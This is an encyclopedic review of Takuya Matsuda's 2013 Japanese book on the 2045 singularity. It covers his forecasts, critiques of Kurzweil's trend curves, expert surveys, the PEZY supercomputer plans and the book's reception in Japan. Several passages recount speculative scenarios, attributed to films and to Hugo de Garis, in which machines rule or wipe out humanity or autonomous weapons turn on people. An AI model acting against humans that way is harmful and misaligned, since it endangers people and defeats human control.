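# Takuya Matsuda's "The 2045 Problem" (2013): its forecasts, its reception in Japan and how they stand

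## The book, its author and the idea it brought to Japan

*The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humankind* (*2045年問題*) is a popular-science paperback by the Japanese astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda. The Tokyo publisher Kosaido released it in January 2013 as number 26 of its Kosaido Shinsho series. A *shinsho* is a small, inexpensive paperback that introduces a subject to general readers. In 223 pages, Matsuda presents the forecast that computers will overtake the human race around 2045 and that nobody can predict what history will look like after that. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had already made this forecast popular in English. In Japan, the forecast and the worries that go with it became known as the "2045 problem".

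Matsuda came to the subject from outside AI research. Born in Osaka in 1943, he took his doctorate at Kyoto University in 1970, taught aeronautical engineering there, and was a professor of earth and planetary sciences at Kobe University from 1992 until he retired in 2006. *Takuya Matsuda*, a speaker's profile from the 2015 computer-security conference CODE BLUE, lists his fields as cosmology, relativity, astrophysics, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. It also mentions aikido and the criticism of pseudoscience. At the time, he was president of the Japan Skeptics society.

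His own research had shown him what faster computers can do. In the mid-1970s he and two colleagues simulated the gas that flows from one star of a close pair to the other and forms a disc around it. To keep the calculation stable, they had to give the gas an artificial stickiness, which blurred the inside of the disc. Eleven years later he returned to the problem with a better numerical method and a vector supercomputer, which applies one operation to a long list of numbers at once. This time, spiral shock waves appeared in the disc. In 1997 astronomers observed a spiral structure in the disc of a real double star, IP Pegasi, as Matsuda, Makita and colleagues recount in *Numerical simulation of accretion discs in close binary systems and discovery of spiral shocks*.

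### The singularity and the words around it

The idea is much older than the book. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to improve its own design would produce a better machine, which would improve itself faster still. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this process in 1993. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a general transformation in 2045, according to The Spectator Australia (2024). Vinge thought that rapidly self-improving AI would bring the singularity about, according to Asia Times, while Kurzweil associated it with the uploading of human personalities into machines.

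The Japanese translation of Kurzweil's book had a title that means "The Birth of the Posthuman" and omits the word "singularity". In *編集にあたって*, his introduction to a special issue of a Japanese computing journal, the computer scientist Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) still described the concept as fairly familiar in the West and little known in Japan. He wrote that most people have at some time imagined computers, or people enhanced by computers, becoming cleverer than humans are now. But they tend to overlook that this new intelligence would then do science, and might solve seemingly hopeless problems within a few years. Tsukamoto thought that anyone who accepts the first idea must also accept the second.

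Matsuda's own definition became more demanding over time. In *2045年問題* (2014), a conference paper that shares its title with the book, he defined the singularity as the point at which the ability of computers far exceeds that of humankind and beyond which history is unpredictable. By the end of that year, in *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* (2014), he required an AI whose capacity is greater than that of all humans combined, and he called such an AI a superintelligence. (The title contains a pun: the Japanese words for "wonder" and "threat" are both pronounced *kyōi*.)

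Matsuda for a time treated artificial general intelligence and "strong AI" as the same thing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks a person can, whereas narrow AI does one kind of task. "Strong AI" is the philosopher John Searle's term. In the 2014 paper Matsuda used it for AI that is conscious, noting that Searle doubted any AI could be, but in the same paragraph he treated "strong" and "general" as synonyms. He also took the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's, as the way to find out whether a machine is conscious. His forecast of "strong AI" therefore contains two predictions, one about what machines will be able to do and one about whether they will have experiences, and the first could come true without the second. In 2017, in the panel discussion *What is the world's new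 common sense, "Singularity"?* with Inoue, Saito and colleagues, he distinguished conscious from unconscious AI and, separately, general from specialised AI. He stressed that a singularity driven by unconscious AI would also change the world.

Both dates in Matsuda's forecast are Kurzweil's. The date for the singularity, 2045, is in the book's title. The date for a machine that passes the Turing test and has a mind of its own, 2029, appears in the 2014 paper, where Matsuda adds that nobody need take it too strictly. In a two-page essay from July 2012, before the book came out, *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"), he gave Kurzweil's date for the Turing test as the mid-2020s and mentioned neither 2029 nor 2045. At the CODE BLUE conference in 2015, he proposed calling the years before 2045 the "pre-singularity".

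### Seven chapters

The contents page shows how Matsuda introduced these ideas to readers with no background. He begins with films, using HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate strong AI and *The Terminator* to illustrate the revolt of the machines. The Japanese animation *Ghost in the Shell* illustrates the replacement of the body by artificial parts, and *The Matrix* life inside a simulation. Between the films, he presents Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially.

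The second chapter covers subjects Matsuda knows well. It explains what a program is and how analogue and digital calculation differ, then moves on to supercomputers, weather forecasting and simulation in astrophysics, with a section on how vague simulation results can be. Chapter 3 deals with how people and computers connect, through input by silent lip movements, facial expression and brain waves, and through displays that use the retina as a screen. Matsuda also describes his own trial of voice input and compares it with typing.

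These interfaces matter to his argument because he expected people to merge with computers before computers could think for themselves. He calls this intelligence amplification, and in the 2014 paper he counts books, search engines and smartphones as early forms of it. His example is chess, where he says the strongest player at the time was a human and a computer working as a team.

Chapter 4 discusses whether a conscious computer is possible and covers the American and European brain projects of the time. One of its headings states that an AI needs a body and an education. The 2014 paper explains that a baby learns by crawling about and putting things in its mouth, so an AI should have a robot body, or a virtual one in a virtual world, and grow up in it. Chapter 5 covers the world after the singularity, and Chapter 6 covers the loss of jobs, from securities traders and lawyers to call-centre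 staff. In Chapter 7, the last, Matsuda considers whether computers can save humankind, and this is where the book differs most from Kurzweil.

### Collapse or transcendence

Matsuda starts from the exhaustion of the Earth's resources, whereas Kurzweil's case for the singularity starts from technological progress. The July 2012 essay opens with the prospect of nine to ten billion people by mid-century and the remark that the planet's resources cannot possibly last if countries as large as China and India live as people do in Japan, America and Europe. It then introduces Kurzweil as a man with an "ultra-optimistic" theory about technology. Matsuda presents resource exhaustion as a problem and Kurzweil's theory as a hope, but does not yet claim that humanity must choose between them.

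By 2014 Matsuda was arguing, in the conference paper, that human prosperity rests on fossil fuels and buried minerals that will run out within decades, not in a century. He dismisses a sustainable society powered by renewable energy as no more than a dream. He reasons that the universe and human society are dynamic systems, so neither can have a static steady state, and he quotes the Buddhist phrase for the impermanence of all things. He concludes that civilisation will either flourish or perish. Industrial society may collapse by the end of the twenty-first century and leave people in what he calls a "new stone age", or humanity may change in kind and become "transcendent man", with the singularity as the dividing line. He adds that people may also die out.

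In the book's last chapter, Matsuda gives two grounds for this outlook. One is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. The team built a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. When they let existing trends continue in the model, growth lasted until resources ran short, and then industry and population fell steeply before 2100.

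The other support is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s. In ecology they describe a prey population *x* and a predator population *y*:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Left alone, the prey multiply at rate α. Encounters between predators and prey reduce the prey (β) and feed the predators (δ), and without food the predators die off at rate γ. This produces an endless cycle in which the predators increase until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover.

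In a chapter about exhausted resources, the natural reading is that industrial society is the predator and its resources are the prey. Oil and ore do not breed, so α is zero. Society then grows as long as the remaining stock exceeds γ/δ, and after that it shrinks towards nothing, with no recovery. The two equations thus produce the new stone age, but only because α is zero. If the resource renews itself up to some ceiling, as forests do, and the ceiling is high enough, the same equations with one added term settle to a constant level at which both society and the resource persist. A dynamic system can therefore have a steady state, and Matsuda's general argument against one fails. The remaining question is whether renewable sources and recycling can supply enough energy and materials for an industrial society. He may be right that they cannot, but the 2014 paper gives no figures.

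This is the main weakness of his either-or, and others have described the alternative it leaves out. The MIT team itself concluded that people could alter the trends and reach a lasting equilibrium. In Japan, where the population is already falling, Yoshinori Hiroi of Kyoto University argues for a "sustainable welfare society" and, beyond it, a steady-state society for the whole world. The dangers he names for Japan are public debt, poverty among the young and social isolation, which have more to do with policy than with natural resources. The Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, has made a similar argument, though neither it nor Hiroi was responding to Matsuda. The council's *「人口縮小社会」という未来* (2020) proposes a sustainable and happy society with a shrinking population.

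In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Q (2025) starts from projections in which the world's population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. He concludes from the experience of the late twentieth century that a population that small could sustain modern civilisation if it were healthy, well fed and well educated. This is an argument against the idea that a shrinking society must return to stone tools, but a weaker one against Matsuda's timetable, because a decline that takes until 2400 would do little to relieve the shortages Matsuda expected within decades.

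Naudé (2023) is even more pessimistic than Matsuda. *Melancholy Hues* calls both green growth and degrowth futile and the collapse of society inevitable, without Matsuda's prospect of a transcendent man. Matsuda's book also considered a middle way, a controlled contraction. One heading in its last chapter reads "a shrinking society or a new stone age?", but the paper a year later no longer included this possibility.

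Another gap is on the hopeful side of the choice. Superhumans and their computers would need energy and materials too, and the 2014 paper does not explain how the singularity would free anyone from the limits that are supposed to bring down everybody else. The book has a section on energy as the key to the future, and an intelligence far above ours might find new sources, but the hope of such a discovery is weak support for an argument that dismisses renewable energy as a dream.

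### What might come after 2045

Matsuda concedes in the 2014 paper that if the singularity is by definition the point past which nobody can predict history, then strictly nothing can be said about the world beyond it. He still speculates about that world, mostly by drawing on other people's guesses.

Kurzweil's scenario is the happy one. In the 2012 essay's long retelling, biotechnology conquers most diseases by mid-century, and molecule-sized robots in the bloodstream repair the body and link the brain to outside computers. The intelligence of these enhanced people comes to more than a trillion times that of all humanity today. (Kurzweil's own figure for the mid-2040s, in the passage that Tsukamoto quotes, is about a billion times.) In the 2014 version, some people upload their minds to computers and live for ever in a simulated reality. Matsuda observes that this is the world of *The Matrix*,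 which the film presents as a horror, and in a heading in his book he asks whether life there would really be so miserable.

The second possibility is that computers rule humanity or destroy it, as in *The Terminator*. In 2012 Matsuda noted that the American military was flying human-controlled drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan and was studying aircraft that could decide for themselves when to fire. He wrote that if such machines turned on people, there would be no way to resist them. Two years later he compared the programme to the building of Skynet, the murderous network in the film, and said there was no guarantee against malfunction.

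The most extreme scenario comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who spent most of the 1990s trying to build an artificial brain at a laboratory near Kyoto. De Garis expects that in the second half of this century people will be able to make "godlike" machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as humans, and that these machines will probably wipe out humanity. He foresees a war beforehand between "Cosmists", who want to build the machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. Matsuda covers both camps in his fifth chapter. As a cosmologist, he plainly enjoyed the final step, in which the machine creates a new universe. He explains that some theories hold that our own universe arose from a fluctuation of the vacuum, and that with enough energy it should be possible in principle to make another.

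Matsuda does not fully endorse any of these outcomes. He attributes each to the person or film it came from, and in the 2012 essay he leaves open whether the future will be like Kurzweil's or Hollywood's. In a 2016 column for University Journal, he expressed a more modest hope than immortality. He wanted a society in which machines do the work that slaves did in the ancient world, and people spend their days on learning, sport and hobbies, like the citizens of Greece and Rome.

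## The grounds for 2045: trend curves, brain projects and expert polls

In his 2014 paper, Matsuda bases the dates 2029 and 2045 only on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. The book also has sections on two large projects to imitate the brain, and by 2015 Matsuda was citing a poll of AI researchers. That year he also began to argue that the singularity might come much sooner than 2045.

### Trend curves

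The law of accelerating returns starts from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components engineers could economically fit on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years, and a common version of the law puts it at 18 months. Seishiro Tsuruho (2016), an adviser to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, calculates in *人工知能の未来* that doubling every 18 months increases performance 100-fold in ten years and ten-billion-fold in fifty.

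Kurzweil extended the law to technology as a whole. According to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), he looked for the same pattern in areas such as genome analysis and communication speeds. He expects this pattern because each generation of tools helps people make the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Tsuruho contrasts this with farming, where people cultivate the best land first, so each additional plot yields less.

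The first of two charts in Matsuda's July 2012 essay plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy between 1900 and 2000, on a vertical axis that runs from a millionth to ten billion. The curve begins long before the integrated circuit, and Kurzweil uses this earlier history to answer people who expect Moore's law to end. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors each replaced the previous technology when it reached its limits, and he expects another technology to replace chips.

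The year 2045 comes from extending this curve. In a passage that Tsukamoto quotes, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. He also expects about $10^12 to be spent on new computing each year, which would buy 10^35 calculations per second. He estimates one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and rounds humanity up to ten billion brains, for a total of 10^26. The machines built in one year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

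Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion. By his figures, new machine capacity would match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he did not consider that a large enough change to call the singularity. Judged by computing power alone, Matsuda's definition from the end of 2014, an AI whose capacity exceeds that of all humans combined, would fit the early 2030s better than 2045.

The curve also has to steepen. Even if $1,000 had bought the chart's maximum in 2000, reaching 10^26 by 2045 would take another sixteen powers of ten, as many as the chart's axis covers for the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil assumes that the growth rate rises, but so far it has not risen enough. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision and 1.8 × 10^15 at its lowest. To reach 10^26 from there, the computation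 that $1,000 buys would have to double every six or seven months for twenty years.

In Kurzweil's defence, exponential growth limits the effect of some errors on his forecast. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thought, yearly doubling makes up the difference in ten years. An error in the growth rate matters far more, because it compounds over the whole period.

A Chapter 2 heading on the contents page of Matsuda's book gives the rise in processing speed as ten million times in twenty years. At that rate, speed would double about 23.3 times in 240 months, or once every 10.3 months. This can be checked against the TOP500 ranking, which began in June 1993. The first leader, a Connection Machine at Los Alamos, ran at 59.7 billion operations per second. Titan, the leader in November 2012, just before the book came out, reached 17.6 quadrillion. The leader in TOP500's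 *June 2026* list (2026) is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 quintillion.

| | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heading in Matsuda's Chapter 2 | 10.3 months | 10,000,000 times |
| Moore's law at 18 months | 18 months | 10,000 times |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1993 to 2012 | 13 months | 430,000 times |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2012 to 2026 | 23 months | 1,200 times |

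Supercomputers improved faster than Moore's law before 2012 because their builders also bought more chips and linked them. Even so, the increase in speed fell well short of ten million times. The fastest machine did not pass ten million times the 1993 speed until 2022, 29 years later. Matsuda may have been thinking of the vector supercomputers of the mid-1980s, the kind he used for his work on gas discs. The best of them reached about a billion operations per second. Japan's K computer was about ten million times as fast in 2011, but that increase took about 25 years. Since the book appeared, growth at the top of the ranking has slowed considerably, though under Kurzweil's law it should speed up.

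The essay's second chart plots the time between major events in the history of the universe against how long ago they happened. On logarithmic axes, the points fall roughly along a straight line. In the caption, Matsuda extends the line and concludes that innovations will arrive minutes or seconds apart by the middle of this century. Such charts were common in Japanese introductions to the subject. Masayuki Hiroguchi of Ricoh Japan used similar ones in *シンギュラリティとは* and credited one to a web page arguing that the singularity will not come any time soon.

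The straight line is weak evidence, because almost any summary of history would produce it. Suppose a historian picks one event from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand, and so on. The gap between each event and the next is then nine-tenths of the event's age, and the points form a perfect line whatever the events were. People know more about recent history than about ancient history, so their lists tend to have this shape. Accused of choosing events selectively, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found a similar line. This clears him of picking events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists were compiled at roughly the same point in history and could share the same bias toward recent events.

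Nobody can read a future date off this chart. Its horizontal axis measures time before the present, so the gaps shrink to nothing at whatever date the chart is drawn. A similar chart drawn in 1900 would have put the flood of innovations in 1900. Matsuda's conclusion about the mid-century requires a further assumption about when the acceleration peaks.

### From fast hardware to intelligence

The most serious objection to the first chart is that computing speed is not the same as intelligence. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, the K computer matched a human brain in 2011, more than a year before Matsuda's book. K simulated weather and materials, but nobody considered it intelligent. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that year that a singularity would need software based on a deep understanding of cognition, and that this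 understanding gets harder to extend as it grows. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome takes up only about 50 million bytes when compressed. But the genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then needs years of experience, and even short instructions can be very hard to work out.

Hideyuki Nakashima and Ichiro Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている*, agree that Kurzweil's hardware argument leaves out programs, but they think this omission makes him too cautious. If engineers pack N times as many components into a chip of the same size, the chip can also hold a program N times as large. When the parts of a computation need to communicate only with their neighbours, as in the graphics processors that run today's language models, speed also rises by a factor of the square root of N. They also hold that a program N times as large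 can handle more than N times the information, and they conclude that progress is an "exponential of the exponential".

This conclusion depends mostly on the claim about larger programs. Multiplying the gain in capacity by the gain in speed gives N to the power of 1.5, and if N grows exponentially, that product also grows exponentially, at a faster rate. A double exponential requires the usefulness of a program to grow exponentially with its size. The number of states a memory can take does grow that way, but that number doesn't measure intelligence. Measurements on language models give the claim little support. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computation reduced a model's prediction error by only about 11%. This does not refute Nakashima and Tsuda, because a small reduction in error can bring a large gain in ability, but they would need a different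 kind of evidence to support their claim.

### Brain projects

Kurzweil expected much of the missing software to come from the brain. In a 2005 talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, he argued that people would have reverse-engineered the brain by 2020. The two brain projects in Matsuda's fourth chapter are the American SyNAPSE programme and Europe's Human Brain Project.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started SyNAPSE in 2008 to develop electronics that work like nerve cells. An ordinary computer moves data back and forth between processor and memory, whereas a brain-like chip stores connection strengths next to the artificial neurons that use them. Its neurons use power mainly when they fire. IBM, the main contractor, aimed for a machine with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion connections that would fit in less than two litres. Its TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million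 neurons and 256 million connections and ran on only about 70 milliwatts. TrueNorth could not learn, so programmers trained a network on other computers and then loaded it onto the chip.

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project for a ten-year grant in January 2013, the month Matsuda's book came out. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in a 2014 open letter that this was premature and that the project was badly run, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed digital atlas of the brain, shared computing services for researchers and two brain-like computers, but no simulated human brain. Lack of biological knowledge was as much an obstacle as computing speed. Researchers did not publish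 the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. The human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes.

The approach that succeeded, deep learning, had appeared three months before the book. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its designers borrowed from the brain only the rough idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections. They showed the network over a million labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusted the connections to improve its answers. The contents page of Matsuda's book has a heading on robots that become clever by themselves, but none that mentions deep learning.

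Kurzweil's emphasis on computing power looks sounder than his faith in brain scanning. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) attributes the past decade's advances, from deep networks to generative AI, partly to increasingly powerful parallel hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. That is much faster than Moore's law, mainly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. The growth therefore depends on investment as well as engineering, and chip price trends cannot predict how long investors will keep paying for it.

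### Expert polls

In the abstract of his December 2014 article, Matsuda wrote that many researchers expect the singularity around 2045. In 2015 he used a poll from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller had asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

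The original survey is a weak basis for a date. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 replies, 72 of them from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were probably more optimistic than most. Twenty-nine of the most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Matsuda's singularity requires more than that, a superintelligence. Respondents as a whole gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of human-level AI, and the most-cited researchers gave 50%. These answers are compatible with a singularity in 2045, but much of the probability falls later.

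Later polls gave quite different dates. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked some 500 AI professionals when machines would match human intelligence, and according to Mal Warwick on Books, the median answers were 2062 for a 50% chance and 2112 for a 90% chance. The research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys, asking researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the 50% date was 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers put it at 2047.

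The 2047 figure is very close to Matsuda's date, but the same survey gives a reason not to rely on it. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. The answers moved by almost seventy years with the wording of the question, and by thirteen years in twelve months, which is evidence of how uncertain researchers are.

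Forecasters outside the research community have moved further. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review of forecasts, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that users of the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2031. Four years earlier, their average estimate was that AGI was about fifty years away. The polls show that 2045 was never a fringe date, and that by 2025 many informed people considered it late.

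### The 2020s forecast and Saito's machine

In the abstract of his October 2015 CODE BLUE talk, *The Singularity is Near*, Matsuda promised to discuss the possibility of a singularity starting from Japan in the 2020s, "much earlier than the year 2045". Neither the book's contents page nor the 2014 paper gives a date for the singularity earlier than 2045.

Matsuda placed his hopes in Motoaki Saito, a doctor who had become a supercomputer builder. Saito's company, PEZY Computing, made chips with 1,024 simple cores and cooled its machines by immersing them in liquid. In 2015 these machines took the first three places in the Green500, a world ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, and IEICE, Japan's society of electronics engineers, gave Saito and two colleagues an award for *Development of energy-efficient supercomputer*. Saito planned to build an exascale computer by 2020. It would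 perform 10^18 operations per second, about 100 times as many as the K computer. Matsuda explained in his University Journal column that Saito then wanted to build a machine with 100 billion cores and 100 trillion connections, to match the neurons and synapses of the human brain. In the 2015 talk, Matsuda said this machine would take up six to eight litres and arrive between 2020 and 2025.

Saito told an interviewer in 2016 how such computers could bring about a singularity. A new AI engine, a thousand times faster than existing ones, would find patterns in huge amounts of data and turn them into hypotheses. An exascale computer would then test these in simulated experiments, because nobody could build enough real ones. He expected to start this loop in 2019 and reach the singularity by 2030. He also hoped to confirm a unified theory of physics this way, but a simulation cannot show that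 the laws its programmers put in are true, since it only works out what follows from them.

The plan collapsed before anyone could try it. Saito was arrested in December 2017 on suspicion of defrauding the government of 431 million yen (Feldman 2017, *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*). His company's chips were then running Gyoukou, the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer. In April 2018 the marine research agency that housed Gyoukou ended the contract and ordered the machine's removal (WikiChip Fuse, *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges*). That July a Tokyo court gave Saito's colleague Daisuke Suzuki a suspended prison sentence for fraud involving about 653 million yen in subsidies. The court found that Suzuki had colluded with Saito, who was still on trial (The Japan Times 2018).

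Even without the scandal, the brain-like machine would have been hard to build. It would have needed 5,000 times as many cores as Gyoukou, which had about 20 million, in a box small enough to carry. PEZY still makes chips, but on a much smaller scale than Saito imagined. *PEZY-SC4s* (Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 2,048 cores and a planned system with 737,280. The system's theoretical peak of 8.6 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) is lower than the speed K reached in 2011.

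Exascale computing, the hardware part of the 2020s forecast, arrived only slightly late, but outside Japan. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, exceeded one exaflop in 2022 on the standard test, which uses high-precision arithmetic. Japan's national machine, Fugaku, had reached 0.442 exaflops on that test and exceeded one exaflop only at lower precision, according to a presentation to ASCAC (2021), an advisory committee of the US Department of Energy. On nine scientific applications, Fugaku ran about 70 times as fast as K, fairly close to Saito's goal of 100. By June 2026 the TOP500 list included five exascale systems, three in the United States, one in Europe and one, LineShine, in China. But PEZY never built Saito's brain-like machine, which was supposed to supply the intelligence. The company now advertises that its chips can run Llama and Qwen, language models from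 American and Chinese companies.

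## How Japan received the book and its call for a Japanese AI

The Japanese name for the millennium computer bug was the "2000 problem", and Matsuda's title made a distant forecast sound like a similar deadline. Sales figures do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell how many people read the book. Matsuda listed a prize from Keibundo, a bookshop chain in western Tokyo, on a slide for one of his talks, but he is the only source for it. The engineers, journalists and officials who took up the subject over the next five years left a clearer record.

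### From a conference paper to a sold-out summit

Engineers responded early. The Japan Network Security Association has had a working group on the singularity since March 2014, and Hiroguchi's June 2015 slides for the group give "2045 problem" as another name for the singularity. Matsuda presented a 2014 paper at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, so he was addressing specialists as well as general readers within a year and a half of the book's publication.

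The Information Processing Society of Japan then devoted much of its magazine's January 2015 issue to the question "Only 30 Years until the Singularity?" Matsuda wrote the first main article, a five-page survey of the kinds of superintelligence, the projects under way and the dangers, to which he added his own political views. Tsukamoto, who introduced the issue, complained that Japan spent almost nothing on research in this area and that the government's long-term science strategy left it out. He wanted the society's members to start a much larger debate and draw in people from other fields, and his contributors included philosophers and science-fiction writers. Tsukamoto taught at Kobe University, where Matsuda had worked, and the issue's most thorough sceptic, Yukio-Pegio Gunji, had been a professor there until 2014.

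In March 2015 the magazine of Japan's electronics engineers published an article by Yamakawa, Ichise and Inoue titled, in translation, "Artificial general intelligence will bring about the technological singularity". That year Matsuda started a discussion series called the Singularity Salon. It inspired a much bigger "Singularity Summit", which the Japanese edition of the technology magazine *WIRED* held in Tokyo on 29 September, with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry as co-host. Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, reported that tickets sold out quickly and that the organisers had to add a second room. More than 600 people came, the largest audience *WIRED* Japan had ever had. Matsuda spoke on "The Path to Singularity", and the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the audience that people had found him a bit odd for discussing human-level AI in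 the 1980s and 1990s.

### How much the book contributed

In the same report, Fumi Nitō of Dentsu credited Matsuda's book with pioneering serious popular discussion of the singularity and spreading the term "2045 problem". Nitō was well placed to judge but not a detached observer. Two years later he brought together a panel of "singularity theorists" that included Matsuda. He also dated the book to 2012, a year too early.

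The timing suggests that the book prepared readers for a rise in interest that had other causes. In a companion article in Dentsu-ho in November 2015, almost three years after the book came out, Nitō asked how many people would have reacted to the number 2045 just two years earlier. He thought the share had risen quickly in the past year or so. Tsuruho still wrote in a 2016 article for IPA that the singularity hypothesis was not widely known, whereas everyone had heard of IBM's Watson and of computers that played shogi (Japanese chess).

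Kurzweil's ideas were also known in Japan before Matsuda's book. The five works that Hiroguchi's article in the special issue lists for further reading include Matsuda's book and three Japanese editions of Kurzweil's, the earliest from 2001. Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University, interviewed Kurzweil for the satellite channel of the public broadcaster NHK, and the interview became a book in 2007. According to Nitō, the singularity idea strongly influenced SoftBank's 30-year vision of 2010.

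The news about AI changed in 2014 and 2015, after deep learning had started to produce results. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran an AI laboratory for the internet company Dwango, told Dentsu-ho that advances in deep learning and neuroscience had led him and two colleagues to discuss brain-like AI in the summer of 2013. He did not mention the book. Tokuda says the special issue was prompted in part by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp's character uploads his mind. In January 2015 NHK broadcast *NEXT WORLD*, a documentary series about life in 2045. An Oxford study of jobs at risk from automation gave the press a more immediate reason to write about AI, and Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues noted that by 2016 the loss of jobs to AI was a daily topic in the media.

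The wording of later documents helps to separate Matsuda's influence from Kurzweil's. A writer could take the 2045 date from Kurzweil, but "2045 problem" is Matsuda's title, so anyone who uses it has probably come across the book or something that draws on it. Hiroguchi's slides use the phrase, while the passages on the singularity in two later government documents do not.

One is an August 2016 report on the next school curriculum by a panel of the Central Council for Education, which advises the education minister. The panel wanted a curriculum that would serve from 2020 to about 2030, and mentioned fears that AI would take people's jobs and make current lessons useless. In a footnote, it adds that some people expect AI to surpass humankind and reach the "singularity" in 2045, and cites Michael Osborne, an associate professor at Oxford, on automation. Kaneo Inoue, who quotes the report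 in an article on careers education, writes that the word "singularity" became known through Kurzweil's book and does not mention Matsuda.

The other is a set of slides that Tsukasa Makino, of the insurance group Tokio Marine's research institute, showed a communications ministry panel in July 2018. He gave Kurzweil's date of about 2045, but on his timeline he wrote "2045→2030?" and put a "pre-singularity" in 2025. He took the timeline partly from a talk by Saito, the supercomputer builder. The slides are a guest's view, not ministry policy, and the reading list does not include Matsuda's book. In both cases the date reached officials, but nothing shows that they got it from Matsuda.

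### The sceptics

Many Japanese researchers preferred not to argue about the date. Koichi Hori (2015), in *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, set aside the question of whether a singularity was possible and proposed design principles for AI research. Others criticized the forecast directly.

Tokuda accepted that technology might advance exponentially, but he objected that laws and institutions showed no sign of doing so. He pointed out that in Japan a robot could use a public road only if its owner fitted it with brake lights and indicators, so that it counted as a vehicle. Self-driving cars would need new rules on licences, insurance and software approval, and nobody could write good rules without tests on real streets. When Tokuda asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil answered that progress would not slow down. Tokuda's objection is a good argument against any forecast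 that society will change completely by a given year. It is weaker against the narrower claim that machines will exceed human ability by then, because a laboratory can build a machine long before the law allows people to use it.

Gunji, a theorist of living systems at Waseda University, titled his contribution *Singularity: Nothing Changes*. He argued that machines can take something away from people only where the two can be compared on a single scale. He calls work of this kind "vertical" computation. But much of human life involves many values that nobody can rank. When two people eat grilled saury, for example, each has a different experience and neither is better, so a computer that could taste the fish would give nobody a reason to stop eating it.

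Gunji supports this with an argument about how the brain makes judgements. In Bayesian inference, a system starts with a range of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that fit new data. Gunji compares this to a climber who always walks uphill and so may get stuck on a low peak. The Italian physicist Tito Arecchi thinks the brain escapes by an inverse step that no algorithm can perform. Gunji thinks a machine could perform such a step by switching to another interpretation of the data and combining it with the first. But nothing determines which alternative to choose, so any program would be only one possible model of judgement and could never replace a particular person's. He concludes that nobody will live for ever inside a computer.

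This is a serious objection to mind uploading but a much weaker one to the rest of Matsuda's forecast. Employers do compare people and machines on a single scale of cost and results, and a machine that cooks saury well could replace a chef even if it tastes nothing. Gunji concedes that machine intelligence may intrude on society, but he regards this as nothing new, since living things have always had to cope with outsiders they cannot understand. He expects such intrusions to make people appreciate plural values more.

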